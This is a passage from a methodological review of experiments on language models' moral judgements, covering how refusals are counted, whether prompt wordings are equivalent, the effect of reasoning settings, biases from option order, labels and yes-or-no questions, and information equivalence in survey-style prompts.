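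Himmelreich also cites GPT-4o-mini as a counterexample, because it doesn't reason and still said yes nearly every time. This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini also said yes in 91% of runs in a further variant where yes meant leaving the lever alone.

The claim that reasoning models are more willing to push in the footbridge case holds for these four models with only some wordings. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini pushed in 71% of runs and o3 in 43%, while the two models without reasoning never did. Most of this difference did not show up with the original prompt, because o3-mini refused to answer it 86% of the time. But GPT-4o-mini, a model without reasoning, had the highest figure for the footbridge, 92% with a different wording, and o3 rarely found the push permissible.

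Himmelreich's explanation for GPT-4o is that "Should I" sounds like a request for advice and triggers safety refusals, which hide a utilitarian default. The data only partly support this. The described prompt also contains "Should I", and GPT-4o said yes to it every time, so the phrase alone can't cause the refusals. When Himmelreich changed "Should I" to "Should you" without describing the scenario, the refusals almost vanished, but 59% of the answers were no and only 38% were yes, so refusals don't fully explain GPT-4o's reluctance under the original wording.

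Himmelreich's supplement prints the described and permissible prompts without the request for the number of deaths. If the models received them in that form, both variants changed two things at once, which would be another confound.

### What to do with refusals

Pfeffer and colleagues sorted refusals into two groups: flat refusals, such as "I'm afraid I cannot help with this", and evasive answers that discuss the dilemma without choosing. They then drew a figure that leaves out the flat refusals, on the grounds that these probably came from restrictions on violent content. Of o1-mini's responses to the footbridge, 33.1% were flat refusals, so its share of yes answers goes from 40.1% to

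40.1 / (100 − 33.1) = 59.9%.

GPT-4o stays at zero, and the gap between the models grows from 40 to 60 points without a single new answer.

The border between the two groups matters too. Many of GPT-4o's responses open with an apology and then discuss the dilemma at length. Himmelreich counted these as evasive, to match the original study, and also tried a stricter rule that counts them as flat refusals. The number of yes answers is the same under both rules, but the share changes as soon as someone drops the refusals. These are GPT-4o's 1,000 responses to the original switch prompt under four ways of counting:

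| Responses counted | Yes answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 303 of 1,000 | 30% |
| All but flat refusals (apologies evasive) | 303 of 863 | 35% |
| All but flat refusals (apologies are refusals) | 303 of 564 | 54% |
| Clear yes or no only | 303 of 510 | 59% |

Dropping refusals is riskier still when the treatment changes how often a model refuses. Describing the footbridge raised o3-mini's yes answers from 2% to 71% and cut its refusals from 86% to zero. With refusals dropped, the rise is from 14% (2 of 14) to 71%. If the model had been made to choose in the 86 runs it refused, the original prompt could have produced anywhere from 2% yes, if all of them were no, to 88%, if all were yes. So the description's effect on o3-mini's choice, as opposed to its willingness to choose, could be anywhere between −17 and +69 percentage points.

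When an experiment uses several dilemmas, a model may also refuse the most violent ones in one condition and answer them in the other, so the averages for the two conditions would cover different dilemmas.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, have a better way to report undecided answers. They study whether models first attend to a person or animal at little risk or to an object that is about to be damaged. They keep undecided answers in the denominator and, where there are many, also report how often the model decided and what it chose when it did. Reporting o3-mini's footbridge answers this way would show that both figures rose when the prompt described the scene. The model decided 14% of the time under the original prompt and 100% under the descriptive one, and the share of yes answers among its decisions rose from 14% to 71%.

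Himmelreich argues that a model's refusal to answer is not evidence of a moral stance. That seems right when the study treats the model as a respondent, at least if rewording the prompt changes whether it refuses. But in a study of advice, the refusal is what the user gets, so it should be counted in the results.

### When two wordings ask the same question

Himmelreich treats all the variants as attempts to measure a model's disposition to endorse the utilitarian option, and calls the reformulations semantically equivalent. This is fair for the reversed options but doubtful for "Should I push?" and "Is it morally permissible to push?", because an act can be permissible without being what one should do.

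GPT-4o-mini's jump on the footbridge from 7% to 92% could therefore be coherent, because the question changed and the answers could mean that pushing is permissible but not required. The jump could also come from a tendency to say yes. Answering yes more often to "Should I" than to "permissible" would be incoherent, and o3 appears to do this, with 43% yes to "Should I" and only 9% to "permissible". But that "Should I" prompt also described the scene, and the "permissible" prompt did not. A fifth prompt, with the description and the word "permissible", would have settled whether o3's answers were incoherent.

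Two wordings should count as equivalent only if an answer to one settles the answer to the other, whatever the respondent's moral view. "Should" and "permissible" are not equivalent in this sense. Both wordings should also give the same facts to someone who has never heard of the trolley problem. The original prompt doesn't do this because it relies on the model to fill in the scene, and about 50 of GPT-4o's 1,000 responses mostly asked for more details. Finally, the person asking and the person acting should be the same in both wordings, whereas "Should you pull the lever?" puts the model at the lever and "Should I?" puts the user there.

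Researchers need to apply these tests before they see any answers. If they throw out wordings that change the results, the remaining results will look robust even if the model's answers depend on the wording. It helps to have people check the wordings. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used a model to rewrite 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten dilemmas. Both judged that all 100 kept the central conflict, and 94% passed every check, including one for unintended changes.

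Four models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged the originals and the rewrites. Small edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Part of the larger figure may come from a change in the task, since the retold versions also dropped the forum's own language and came with different instructions. Changing only the procedure, such as asking for the explanation before the verdict, had an even larger effect. Procedures with fixed answer options produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

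Most of the 7.5% effect of small edits could be ordinary variation between runs. Given the identical text three times, each model gave inconsistent answers on 4% to 13% of dilemmas.

Repeating a prompt on the same day can understate how much the answers vary. Himmelreich collected the first set of answers on March 5, 2026 and the variants on March 14. In those nine days, GPT-4o's share of yes answers to the original switch prompt fell from 30% to 14%, although the prompt, the settings and the dated version of the model were the same. The drop is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In each quarter of the first session, the share was between 30.0% and 30.4%. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's filters or servers, but didn't record the code that OpenAI returns to identify the system behind each response.

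This drift doesn't undo the comparison between variants, which all date from March 14, but it is as large as many of the effects that researchers report. It isn't inevitable either. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, sent thousands of identical prompts to three models again after days or weeks. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer about 98% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 86% of the time, but its changes cancelled out and its average stance hardly moved. (A later section deals with how to schedule runs against drift.)

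### Reasoning as a treatment

Even with perfect prompts, comparing o1-mini with GPT-4o would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models probably differ in other ways too.

Model size is a serious rival explanation to reasoning. GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini both answered yes to the original switch prompt in at least 99% of runs, though only o3-mini is a reasoning model. Results from the Moral Machine, a task in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, also support this explanation. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, the number of people in each group almost completely determined whom o1-mini spared, while the full-size o1 followed the pattern of GPT-4o. If reasoning had caused o1-mini's behaviour, o1, which is also a reasoning model, should have behaved the same way.

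A researcher who assigns the reasoning setting within one model avoids this problem, because the trained model stays the same.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) compared five models' verdicts on 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and off, taking the majority verdict from three runs per setting. Turning reasoning on changed the verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Even the larger figures are close to the variation between repeated runs, since the three runs within a single setting disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

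A rate of changed verdicts also doesn't show which way the verdicts changed, so it can't show a turn towards utilitarianism. The models in Madur's study named the ethical theory behind each answer, which is more informative. DeepSeek named utilitarianism 43% of the time with reasoning off and 48% with it on, and GPT-5.5 went from 30% to 34%. The other three models barely changed, and none of the shifts was statistically significant.

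This is weak evidence against the idea that reasoning by itself makes models more utilitarian. Only 15 of the scenarios were trolley problems, and a model's label for its own reasoning may be wrong. The switch dilemma couldn't have shown an increase, because all five models already approved of pulling the lever when they answered without reasoning.

Turning reasoning on produces very different amounts of it in different models. In Madur's study, Claude used an average of 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Gemini's reasoning could be turned down but not off. Huang found that models often write no reasoning even when it is requested. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote none in 96.5% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 5 in 99.1% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 60.5%. A study that finds no effect of reasoning at this setting may have compared two conditions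 in which the model mostly wrote no reasoning.

If a model doesn't reason in every run where it is asked to, researchers can compare all runs by the setting requested and report how much reasoning each setting produced. Keeping only the runs in which the model reasoned could mean comparing hard dilemmas with all dilemmas, because a model may reason more about the ones it finds hard. Drug trials face the same problem when some patients don't take their pills, and they usually compare all patients by the treatment they were assigned and report how many took it.

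Averages over several models can also mislead. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models made healthcare allocation decisions and chose to allocate at random more often with reasoning on (88.0%) than off (81.5%). Two of the seven model families produced most of this shift. DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured one patient in 32.8% of cases with reasoning off and 1.7% with it on. The five families that hardly changed had rarely favoured that patient even with reasoning off.

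The effect of reasoning can also depend on the rest of the prompt. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether models acting as agents will pay to avoid killing animals. When the prompt included an instruction about morality, models drove over fewer animals if they reasoned more. Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 8.3% of the animals with a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens and 2.7% with 8,000. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 20.3% at low effort and 10.2% at high effort. Without the moral instruction, more reasoning made no difference.

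Reasoning is also a bundled treatment, because it adds both moral considerations and a lot of text. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) separates the two with a filler task. Before acting, a model either reasons about what is at stake or restates the situation in detail without evaluating it, with the same budget of 512 tokens. In both models tested this way, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B, moral reasoning brought the action closer to the model's own judgement than the filler did. OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the budget in only 8% of runs, compared with 90% for Llama-3.1-8B, so OLMo-3's result mostly shows the effect of reasoning that was cut short.

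Li and colleagues kept the beginning of a model's reasoning fixed and inserted either a general rule that people and animals come before property or a factual reminder about the scene. The rule made models choose the person or animal more often, by 19 to 38 points, while the reminders shifted choices towards the object by at most 5.2 points. The content of the added reasoning evidently mattered much more than the extra length.

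### Many prompts, chosen in advance

Researchers can measure how much a result depends on wording by using many variants of the prompt, testing each one in both conditions, and calculating a treatment effect for each variant. The effects will differ between variants if the wording changes the treatment effect, but not if it only raises the rate of yes answers equally in both conditions. The researchers then report the average effect and its spread across variants.

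Himmelreich's figures show why the spread across wordings should be reported along with the average, although they compare models rather than assigned conditions. In the switch dilemma, o3-mini's yes rate is higher than GPT-4o's by 86, 86, 0 and 1 percentage points for the four wordings. The average difference is 43 points and the standard deviation is 49, but no wording produces a difference close to 43.

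Running each wording more times reduces the standard error of its yes rate, from at most 5 percentage points with 100 runs to at most 1.6 with 1,000, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement between wordings. With 1,000 runs per condition, running 50 wordings 20 times each would usually give a better estimate of the effect than running one wording 1,000 times.

The average also depends on which variants the researcher includes. If Himmelreich had tested three described prompts and one original, the gap on the switch would have looked much smaller. It is better to list the features that might matter and test every combination. For example, the prompts could vary in whether they name or describe the scene, whether they ask "should" or "permissible", the order of the options, and whether they include the number of deaths. This would give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 prompts, which would also show which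 feature triggers GPT-4o's refusals. Results for "should" and "permissible" belong in separate averages because these are different questions. If the study includes people, each participant can receive one of the same 16 prompts at random.

Trying out prompts is so cheap that researchers should choose them before they see results. Madur's whole experiment of 3,000 requests took about an hour and cost about $30. Suppose a treatment has no effect on average, but the wording moves the measured effect up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher who tries ten wordings and reports the most striking increase will find about 15 points on average. (The 10 points are invented.)

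Preregistration guards against choosing prompts or models after seeing the results. Researchers publish a dated plan that lists the exact prompts, the model versions, the reasoning settings, the number of runs, the treatment of refusals and the main comparison. Himmelreich recommends preregistration but didn't preregister this study. The data files cover 16 models from four companies, but the paper is about OpenAI's models. Without a plan, readers can't tell when Himmelreich chose that focus.

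A preregistered plan doesn't show what researchers tried before writing it. They can disclose their pilot runs. They can also register a procedure for generating wordings and produce the prompts only afterwards, so that nobody has seen a model's answers to them when the plan is fixed.

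## How do option order, labels and yes-or-no questions produce false preferences?

If every prompt puts the same kind of option first, a model that tends to pick the first option will seem to favour that kind, even if the researchers chose the prompts in advance. The same problem arises if a model tends to pick "Case 1" or answer "no", and that label or answer always goes with the same kind of option. Counterbalancing corrects for this by presenting each option equally often in each position and under each label. Psychologists do this routinely with human participants, but an influential early comparison of models and people left it out.

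### A preference for "Case 1"

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested four models from 2023 on the Moral Machine task: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. A program generated 50,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the models had to say which of two outcomes, called Case 1 and Case 2, was better. In one scenario, the car either drives on and kills three elderly people crossing on a red light (Case 1) or swerves into a barrier and kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy (Case 2). Takemoto gave GPT-4 only 10,000 of the scenarios to save money.

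The two groups can differ in several ways at once, such as number, age, sex and whether they are obeying the law, so a single answer doesn't show which difference mattered. Takemoto therefore calculated the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each attribute. For group size, it is

AMCE = P(spared | larger group) − P(spared | smaller group),

averaged over everything else that varies between scenarios. If a model spared the larger group in 80% of the scenarios that set a larger group against a smaller one (an invented figure), the AMCE would be 80 − 20 = 60 points. An AMCE of zero means that the attribute made no difference on average.

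Takemoto compared the models' AMCEs with those of people who had used the original Moral Machine website. Most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people did. The two GPT models' AMCEs were closest to people's overall. Several of GPT-4's preferences were stronger than people's, however, and Takemoto concluded that models might make more uncompromising decisions. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked it to explain such choices, it often wrongly answered that fewer people would die.

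The AMCE isolates the effect of an attribute only if nothing else varies along with it. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the program that generated the scenarios distributed the attributes unevenly between the two cases. In their replication, choosing Case 1 spared more characters in 6,256 (75%) of the 8,342 scenarios about group size. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have spared the larger group 75% of the time, for an AMCE of 75 − 25 = 50 percentage points.

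The same model would also have seemed to favour pets over humans, the old over the young, and men over women, because Case 1 spared the first group in each pair about 75% of the time. When the choice was between passengers and pedestrians, passengers were always in one case and pedestrians in the other.

Oh and Demberg rewrote the program so that each attribute was equally likely to appear in either case. Case 1 now spared more characters in 4,098 of 8,361 scenarios, or 49%, and a model that always answered "Case 1" would have an AMCE of about −2 points.

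Few models are as extreme as that. Suppose a model's answers have nothing to do with the content, and it picks Case 1 in a share *c* of scenarios. If Case 1 spares the larger group in a share *s* of them, the model spares the larger group with probability *cs* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*), and the false AMCE is

2[*cs* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)] − 1 = (2*c* − 1)(2*s* − 1).

The false preference is the tendency to choose one case multiplied by the imbalance in the scenarios. It disappears if either is zero, but researchers control only the imbalance.

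The formula also suggests that the imbalance had only a small effect on Takemoto's results. When Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with Llama 2, it chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers. If that lean was the same across all scenario types, it would create a false preference for larger groups of only 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 points.

A bias toward one case can hide a real preference as well as create a false one. On the rebalanced scenarios, GPT-4 chose Case 2 in 59% of its responses and Case 1 in 33%. With the original imbalance, a uniform bias of that size would subtract about 14 points from the measured preference for larger groups and add about 14 points to the measured preference for humans over pets.

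### Position, label or content

The main evidence against the Llama 2 result comes from Oh and Demberg's test of different labels. They kept the original scenarios but called the cases (A) and (B), and Llama 2 then either gave no valid answer or almost always chose (B). Its AMCEs almost entirely reversed, as the formula predicts, because a model that never picks the first case has *c* = 0, which turns +50 points into −50.

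They then tested four open-source models on the rebalanced scenarios with several small changes to the prompt. In one variant, they swapped the labels, so "Case 2" came first on the page, but left the descriptions in place. In another, they swapped the descriptions but not the labels. The table shows how often the models' choice of whom to spare changed from the original prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 (7B) | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
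|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels replaced by (A) and (B) | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Labels swapped | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Descriptions swapped | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| *Same choice under all 16 prompts tested* | *0%* | *0.01%* | *1.3%* | *12.6%* |

Two independent guesses would differ 50% of the time. The models answered at a temperature of 0.6, so some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs.

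Comparing the results of the two swaps can show whether a model chooses by content, position or label. If it chooses by content, neither swap changes its choice. If it always picks whatever comes second on the page, swapping the descriptions changes its choice but swapping the labels doesn't. If it always picks "Case 2", either swap alone changes its choice.

Mistral's 10% and 78% are consistent with picking options by position. Oh and Demberg describe the pattern as a preference for a label, but a model with that preference would have changed its choices in both tests.

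None of these habits, alone or combined, explains Llama 3.1's choices, because swapping the labels changed more of them than swapping the descriptions did. Oh and Demberg suspect that putting the second label before the first disrupts models' answers because that order is unusual. They found some evidence for this in a control task with an obvious answer, in which one case kills a group of people and the other spares them. Llama 3.1 chose to spare them 98% of the time when (A) came before (B), but only 79% of the time when (B) came first. A counterbalanced study should therefore swap the descriptions and keep the labels in their usual order.

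The control task also shows that the large model understood the format. Its accuracy averaged 99% over the prompt variants with the usual labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2". Llama 2 averaged 90% with these labels and 51% with (A) and (B), which is no better than guessing, so its answers to dilemmas with (A) and (B) labels are almost no evidence of its preferences.

To find out which preferences survived, Oh and Demberg selected, for each attribute, about 1,000 pairs of cases that differed only in that attribute. They compared the answer to the original prompt with the answers to two prompts that swapped the descriptions, under each set of labels. They counted a pair as flipped unless all three answers agreed. Random guesses would all match a quarter of the time, so the flip rate expected by chance is 75%, not 50%.

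| Attribute | Pairs on which Llama 3.1 (70B) flipped |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 4% |
| More or fewer characters | 16% |
| Higher or lower social status | 39% |
| Young or old | 73% |
| Women or men | 76% |
| Fit or unfit | 78% |

Llama 3.1 clearly preferred to save humans over pets and more characters over fewer. Its preference on social status was less stable, and it did no better than chance on age, sex and fitness. Oh and Demberg also report that Mistral had some consistent preference for humans and for larger groups, based on its average over all the prompt variants. But when the order of the descriptions was swapped, Mistral reversed its preference on 87% of the human-pet pairs and 65% of the group-size pairs, so the average mostly reflects variants that kept the original order.

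Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason about moral dilemmas, which is a stronger claim than the flips support. A respondent who thinks that sex shouldn't decide who lives has no reason to favor the women over the men, and may well go by position when forced to choose. But the flips do rule out reporting the result as a preference for either group.

They also say that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements can't be upheld. This is well supported for Llama 2 but less certain for GPT-4, which they ran on the rebalanced scenarios but not with the changed prompts. GPT-4 still showed fairly consistent preferences on several attributes, though many differed substantially from those in Takemoto's study.

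### Saying "no" and doing nothing

Yes-or-no questions have the same problem, even though they have no cases to label. "No" is itself a label, and in most trolley problems it always goes with doing nothing. Someone who answers "no" to "Should I pull the lever?" might object to pulling it, prefer doing nothing in general, or tend to say "no" whatever the question.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked language models either to answer as a person would or to advise someone on what to do. Their first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the greater good, and the models were more altruistic than the participants. In the others, the better total outcome conflicted with a moral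 rule. The models usually endorsed doing nothing in these dilemmas and showed a stronger omission bias than people, which is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action.

In a preregistered second study with 474 participants (the preprint gives 490), they reworded the question so that the same physical action went with "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. With the switch dilemma, a researcher could ask half the time whether to pull the lever and half the time whether to leave it alone. These answers are invented:

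| | "Should I pull the lever?" | "Should I leave the lever alone?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% (pull) | 40% (leave) | 30% |
| No | 80% (leave) | 60% (pull) | 70% |

The rows show the yes-no bias. The model says "no" 70% of the time on average, 20 points more than it would if it favoured neither word. The diagonals show the bias towards inaction. The model leaves the lever alone in 80% of answers to one question and 40% of answers to the other. The average is 60%, which is 10 points above an even split.

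The word "no" accounts for 20 of the 30 points by which inaction exceeds 50% on the usual question. A researcher who asked only that question would see 80% inaction and might blame the whole excess on omission bias. A model that always answered "no" would show 100% inaction on the usual question and 50% averaged over both questions.

The 60% could also come from a rule against killing. In the switch dilemma, doing nothing both avoids action and obeys that rule. Researchers can separate omission bias from rule-following by adding dilemmas in which a moral rule requires action. Suppose the trolley is heading for one person, and the bystander has promised to protect him by diverting it, which would kill five others. Keeping the promise means pulling the lever, but doing nothing saves more people. A respondent with a strong omission bias would leave the lever alone in both dilemmas.

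Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again in their second study. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, whereas people showed no such bias. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 among the models, and another version of its abstract names GPT-4o as the only exception to the yes-no bias.

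| | Omission bias | Bias towards "no" |
|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | Models in general: stronger than in people | No |
| The other models | Models in general: stronger than in people | Yes |

(Whether a larger bias in models counts as an "amplified" human one is a matter for a later section.)

Answering "no" to both versions isn't always a contradiction. Someone who believes every choice in a dilemma is wrong can consistently answer "no" when asked whether each one is morally acceptable. But two "no" answers are useless as advice about what to do, since the person at the lever must either pull it or not.

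The historical and sacrificial dilemmas common in this research are very different from what people usually ask chatbots. Cheung and colleagues therefore ran a third study, also preregistered, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. According to 404 Media, the posts came from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the topics included roommates and family dogs. The models showed both biases again. The biases are therefore unlikely to come only from stock scenarios about killing, on which companies may have trained models to be cautious.

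In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably arise from this training. The two versions of a model share the same original training text, but fine-tuning combines several treatments. It teaches a model to follow instructions, please human raters and avoid harmful requests, and any of these could favour "no" and inaction.

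### The word, its place on the page and the verdict

Rewording the question reveals a yes-no bias but doesn't fully explain it. The bias could come from the words "yes" and "no" themselves, from their order in the instructions, where "yes" usually comes first, or from the fact that "yes" affirms whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these three influences in tests of ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas, some of them from Cheung and colleagues' research.

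Huang first asked each question in two forms, whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it. The measure, call it *d*, is how much more often the model endorsed the utilitarian course when "yes" endorsed it than when "no" did. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means a pull towards "no". Huang then measured it with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first:

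pull of the word = ½(*d* with yes first + *d* with no first)

pull of the position = ½(*d* with yes first − *d* with no first)

When "yes" came first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning endorsed the utilitarian course 91 percentage points less often if that meant answering "yes" rather than "no" (*d* = −0.91). The word accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21, because the model also leaned towards whichever answer came last. With "no" first, the position effect reverses, so *d* would be about −0.49.

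To isolate any lean towards affirming the proposal, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied their order and which one stood for affirming it. Any lean that remains can't come from the word "yes" or the order of the options.

| Model, reasoning off | *d*, yes first | Word | Position | Affirming the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
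| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

(Some answers from the two Claude models couldn't be decoded, so their figures are less certain.)

GPT-5.6 Luna would pass a test that only reversed the question, since its *d* is close to zero. But with neutral labels it had the strongest bias towards affirming of any model tested, and Huang found the bias again with other pairs of labels. Luna may be biased towards affirming but against the word "yes", so that the two biases cancel out when affirming means answering "yes".

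Later models don't necessarily share the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards "yes", and some models had almost no bias towards either word. Reasoning shrank the largest surface biases, moving Sonnet 4.5's *d* by 0.70 towards zero, but it didn't remove every kind of bias in every model. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting came closest to having no bias, with small values throughout. Although the study has 1.35 million answers, each estimate rests on at most 18 dilemmas, and Huang didn't adjust the intervals for the large number of comparisons.

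Researchers can also remove the answer options. Huang asked models to state a decision in their own words, then had models from two families classify each reply without judging the dilemma themselves. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of replies, and they agreed on 99.3% of those they both classified. The decisions correlated well with separate ratings of how acceptable each course of action was (a median of 0.87 across model settings). Free text takes more work to process, but researchers don't have to guess which words or labels will bias a model's answers.

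### What an average over both orders hides

Counterbalancing option order makes the average fairer, but it also tempts researchers to report only the average, which can hide the effect of order. Suppose one model chooses to push the man off the footbridge in half of its runs, whichever option comes first, and another always chooses the first option. Both have a push rate of 50% over the two orders, but the first model's answers are evenly split on pushing, while the second's show no preference about it. The difference appears only when the push rate is reported separately for each order. The first model's rate is 50% in both orders, while the second's is 100% when pushing is listed first and 0% when it is listed second.

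Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Do large language models rank moral values?* how much information averaging can hide. They asked models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, among them physical care, loyalty, fairness and respect for authority. The seven principles form 21 pairs, and the study used six sets of acts of differing severity, which made 126 pairs of acts, each shown in both orders. The five models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all run without reasoning.

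Wasson and colleagues tested whether the answers could come from a ranking of the principles. A ranking must be transitive, so a model that judges *x* worse than *y* and *y* worse than *z* must also judge *x* worse than *z*. The researchers measured the probability that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first word instead of counting repeated answers, so variation between runs can't explain their results.

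Each model had 12 sets of answers, one for each combination of severity and order. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking when the model had to favour the higher-ranked violation at least half the time. When it had to do so at least 90% of the time, 8 sets fitted one, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. Most of the changes may have been smaller, since a single pair moving from 51% to 49% is enough to change a ranking. But an order effect of any size is a defect in a ranking meant to express moral priorities.

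When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair, the disorder disappeared. Four of the five models had a complete ranking that placed physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people did in an earlier study. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in their separate sets.

An invented example with three violations shows how this can happen. Each figure is the probability of judging the first violation worse than the second.

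| Pair | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* worse than *y* | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| *y* worse than *z* | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| *x* worse than *z* | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the original order, *x* is worse than *y*, *y* is worse than *z*, and *z* is worse than *x*, which forms a cycle. Reversing the order reverses the cycle. The average ranks *x* first, *y* second and *z* last, although the model never gave answers that fit this ranking.

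Wasson and colleagues call such a ranking an illusion. That may be too strong when the average is taken only over option orders. If position adds a constant bias, the average is the best available estimate of what the model would answer without it. But their averages also combine six different sets of acts, so they hide differences between the sets as well. Human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts in every set, which could explain why those two principles end up at opposite ends of the ranking.

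The effect of a treatment can depend on order too. Huang found that the wording and order of the answers mattered most when a model was nearly undecided, and hardly at all when it was firmly on one side. A treatment that makes a model more decided will therefore shrink the pull of position at the same time. In the footbridge experiment, the results might look like this (invented figures):

| Share choosing to push | Control | Treatment | Treatment effect |
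|---|---|---|---|
| Push listed first | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Push listed second | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| Average | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

A study that always listed the push first would report half the average effect, even though its control and treatment used the same order. Both conditions should include both orders, and the report should give the effect for each order.

Human participants need the same counterbalancing as models, which is hard to arrange when their answers were already collected in a single order. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave models the exact questions and response format that people had seen for its main comparison, and used supplementary tests to check the models for response biases.

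## What else does a model assume when one detail of a dilemma changes?

Many treatments change a fact in a dilemma, whereas swapping the order of the options does not. When a fact changes, respondents may also change their assumptions about facts the text never mentions. This can confound an experiment even if the two versions differ by a single word and researchers assign them at random.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who break a rule lose some of their protection from harm. (The example and its figures are invented.) In the control version of the switch dilemma, the person on the side track has permission to be there. In the treatment version, the person is trespassing. Nothing in the text gives an age, but 10% of respondents picture a teenager in the control and 60% do in the treatment. Respondents divert the trolley 40% of the time if they picture a teenager and 60%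 of the time if they picture an adult, and the trespassing itself makes no difference to them. The shares who divert the trolley are then

control: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 60 = 58%

treatment: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48%

The researcher would conclude that respondents protect trespassers more than other people, when they were only protecting teenagers.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, define the condition that fails here. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they leave respondents with the same beliefs about its background. For a respondent *u*, write B(*u*, t) for the background beliefs that *u* would hold after reading the treatment and B(*u*, c) for those after reading the control. Information equivalence requires that

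B(*u*, t) = B(*u*, c)

for every respondent. Without it, the 10 points are still a real effect of the word "trespassing", but the researcher can't credit them to rule-breaking.

Dafoe and colleagues expected that changing one detail would often change what people assume about others, because people use what they know about the world to fill gaps. In 2015 they gave 3,080 Americans a scenario about a country building nuclear weapons, and varied whether the country was a democracy. They also asked what participants believed about ten background facts, such as the country's region, wealth and main religion ten years earlier. In the basic version, beliefs about all ten differed between the two conditions. Participants who read about a democracy were more likely to picture a rich, mostly Christian ally of the United States.

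These extra questions are placebo tests, which check for an effect where there should be none. A good one concerns a fact that the treatment couldn't have caused, but that respondents might infer from it and that might sway their answer. In the trolley example, the researcher could ask how old the person on the track is, since trespassing doesn't change anyone's age. A failed placebo test doesn't always overturn the main result. Dafoe and colleagues found that Americans were less willing to attack a democracy in every version they tried, including the one that best balanced background beliefs.

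### Raising a price and changing the shop

In an ordinary experiment, a shopper has a real income and remembers last week's prices, and random assignment balances such facts between conditions. When a model simulates a shopper, it fills in any background the prompt leaves out.

Gui and Toubia studied what happens to those supplied facts. They chose a popular product in each of 40 grocery categories and gave each product 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price. For each question, they collected 50 answers per product and price from the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, for a total of 22,000.

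The model first had to fill in blanks. When the product's current price was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand and a later expiry date. This amounts to a placebo test, and the model failed it, because a price that an experimenter sets today can't change what someone paid last month.

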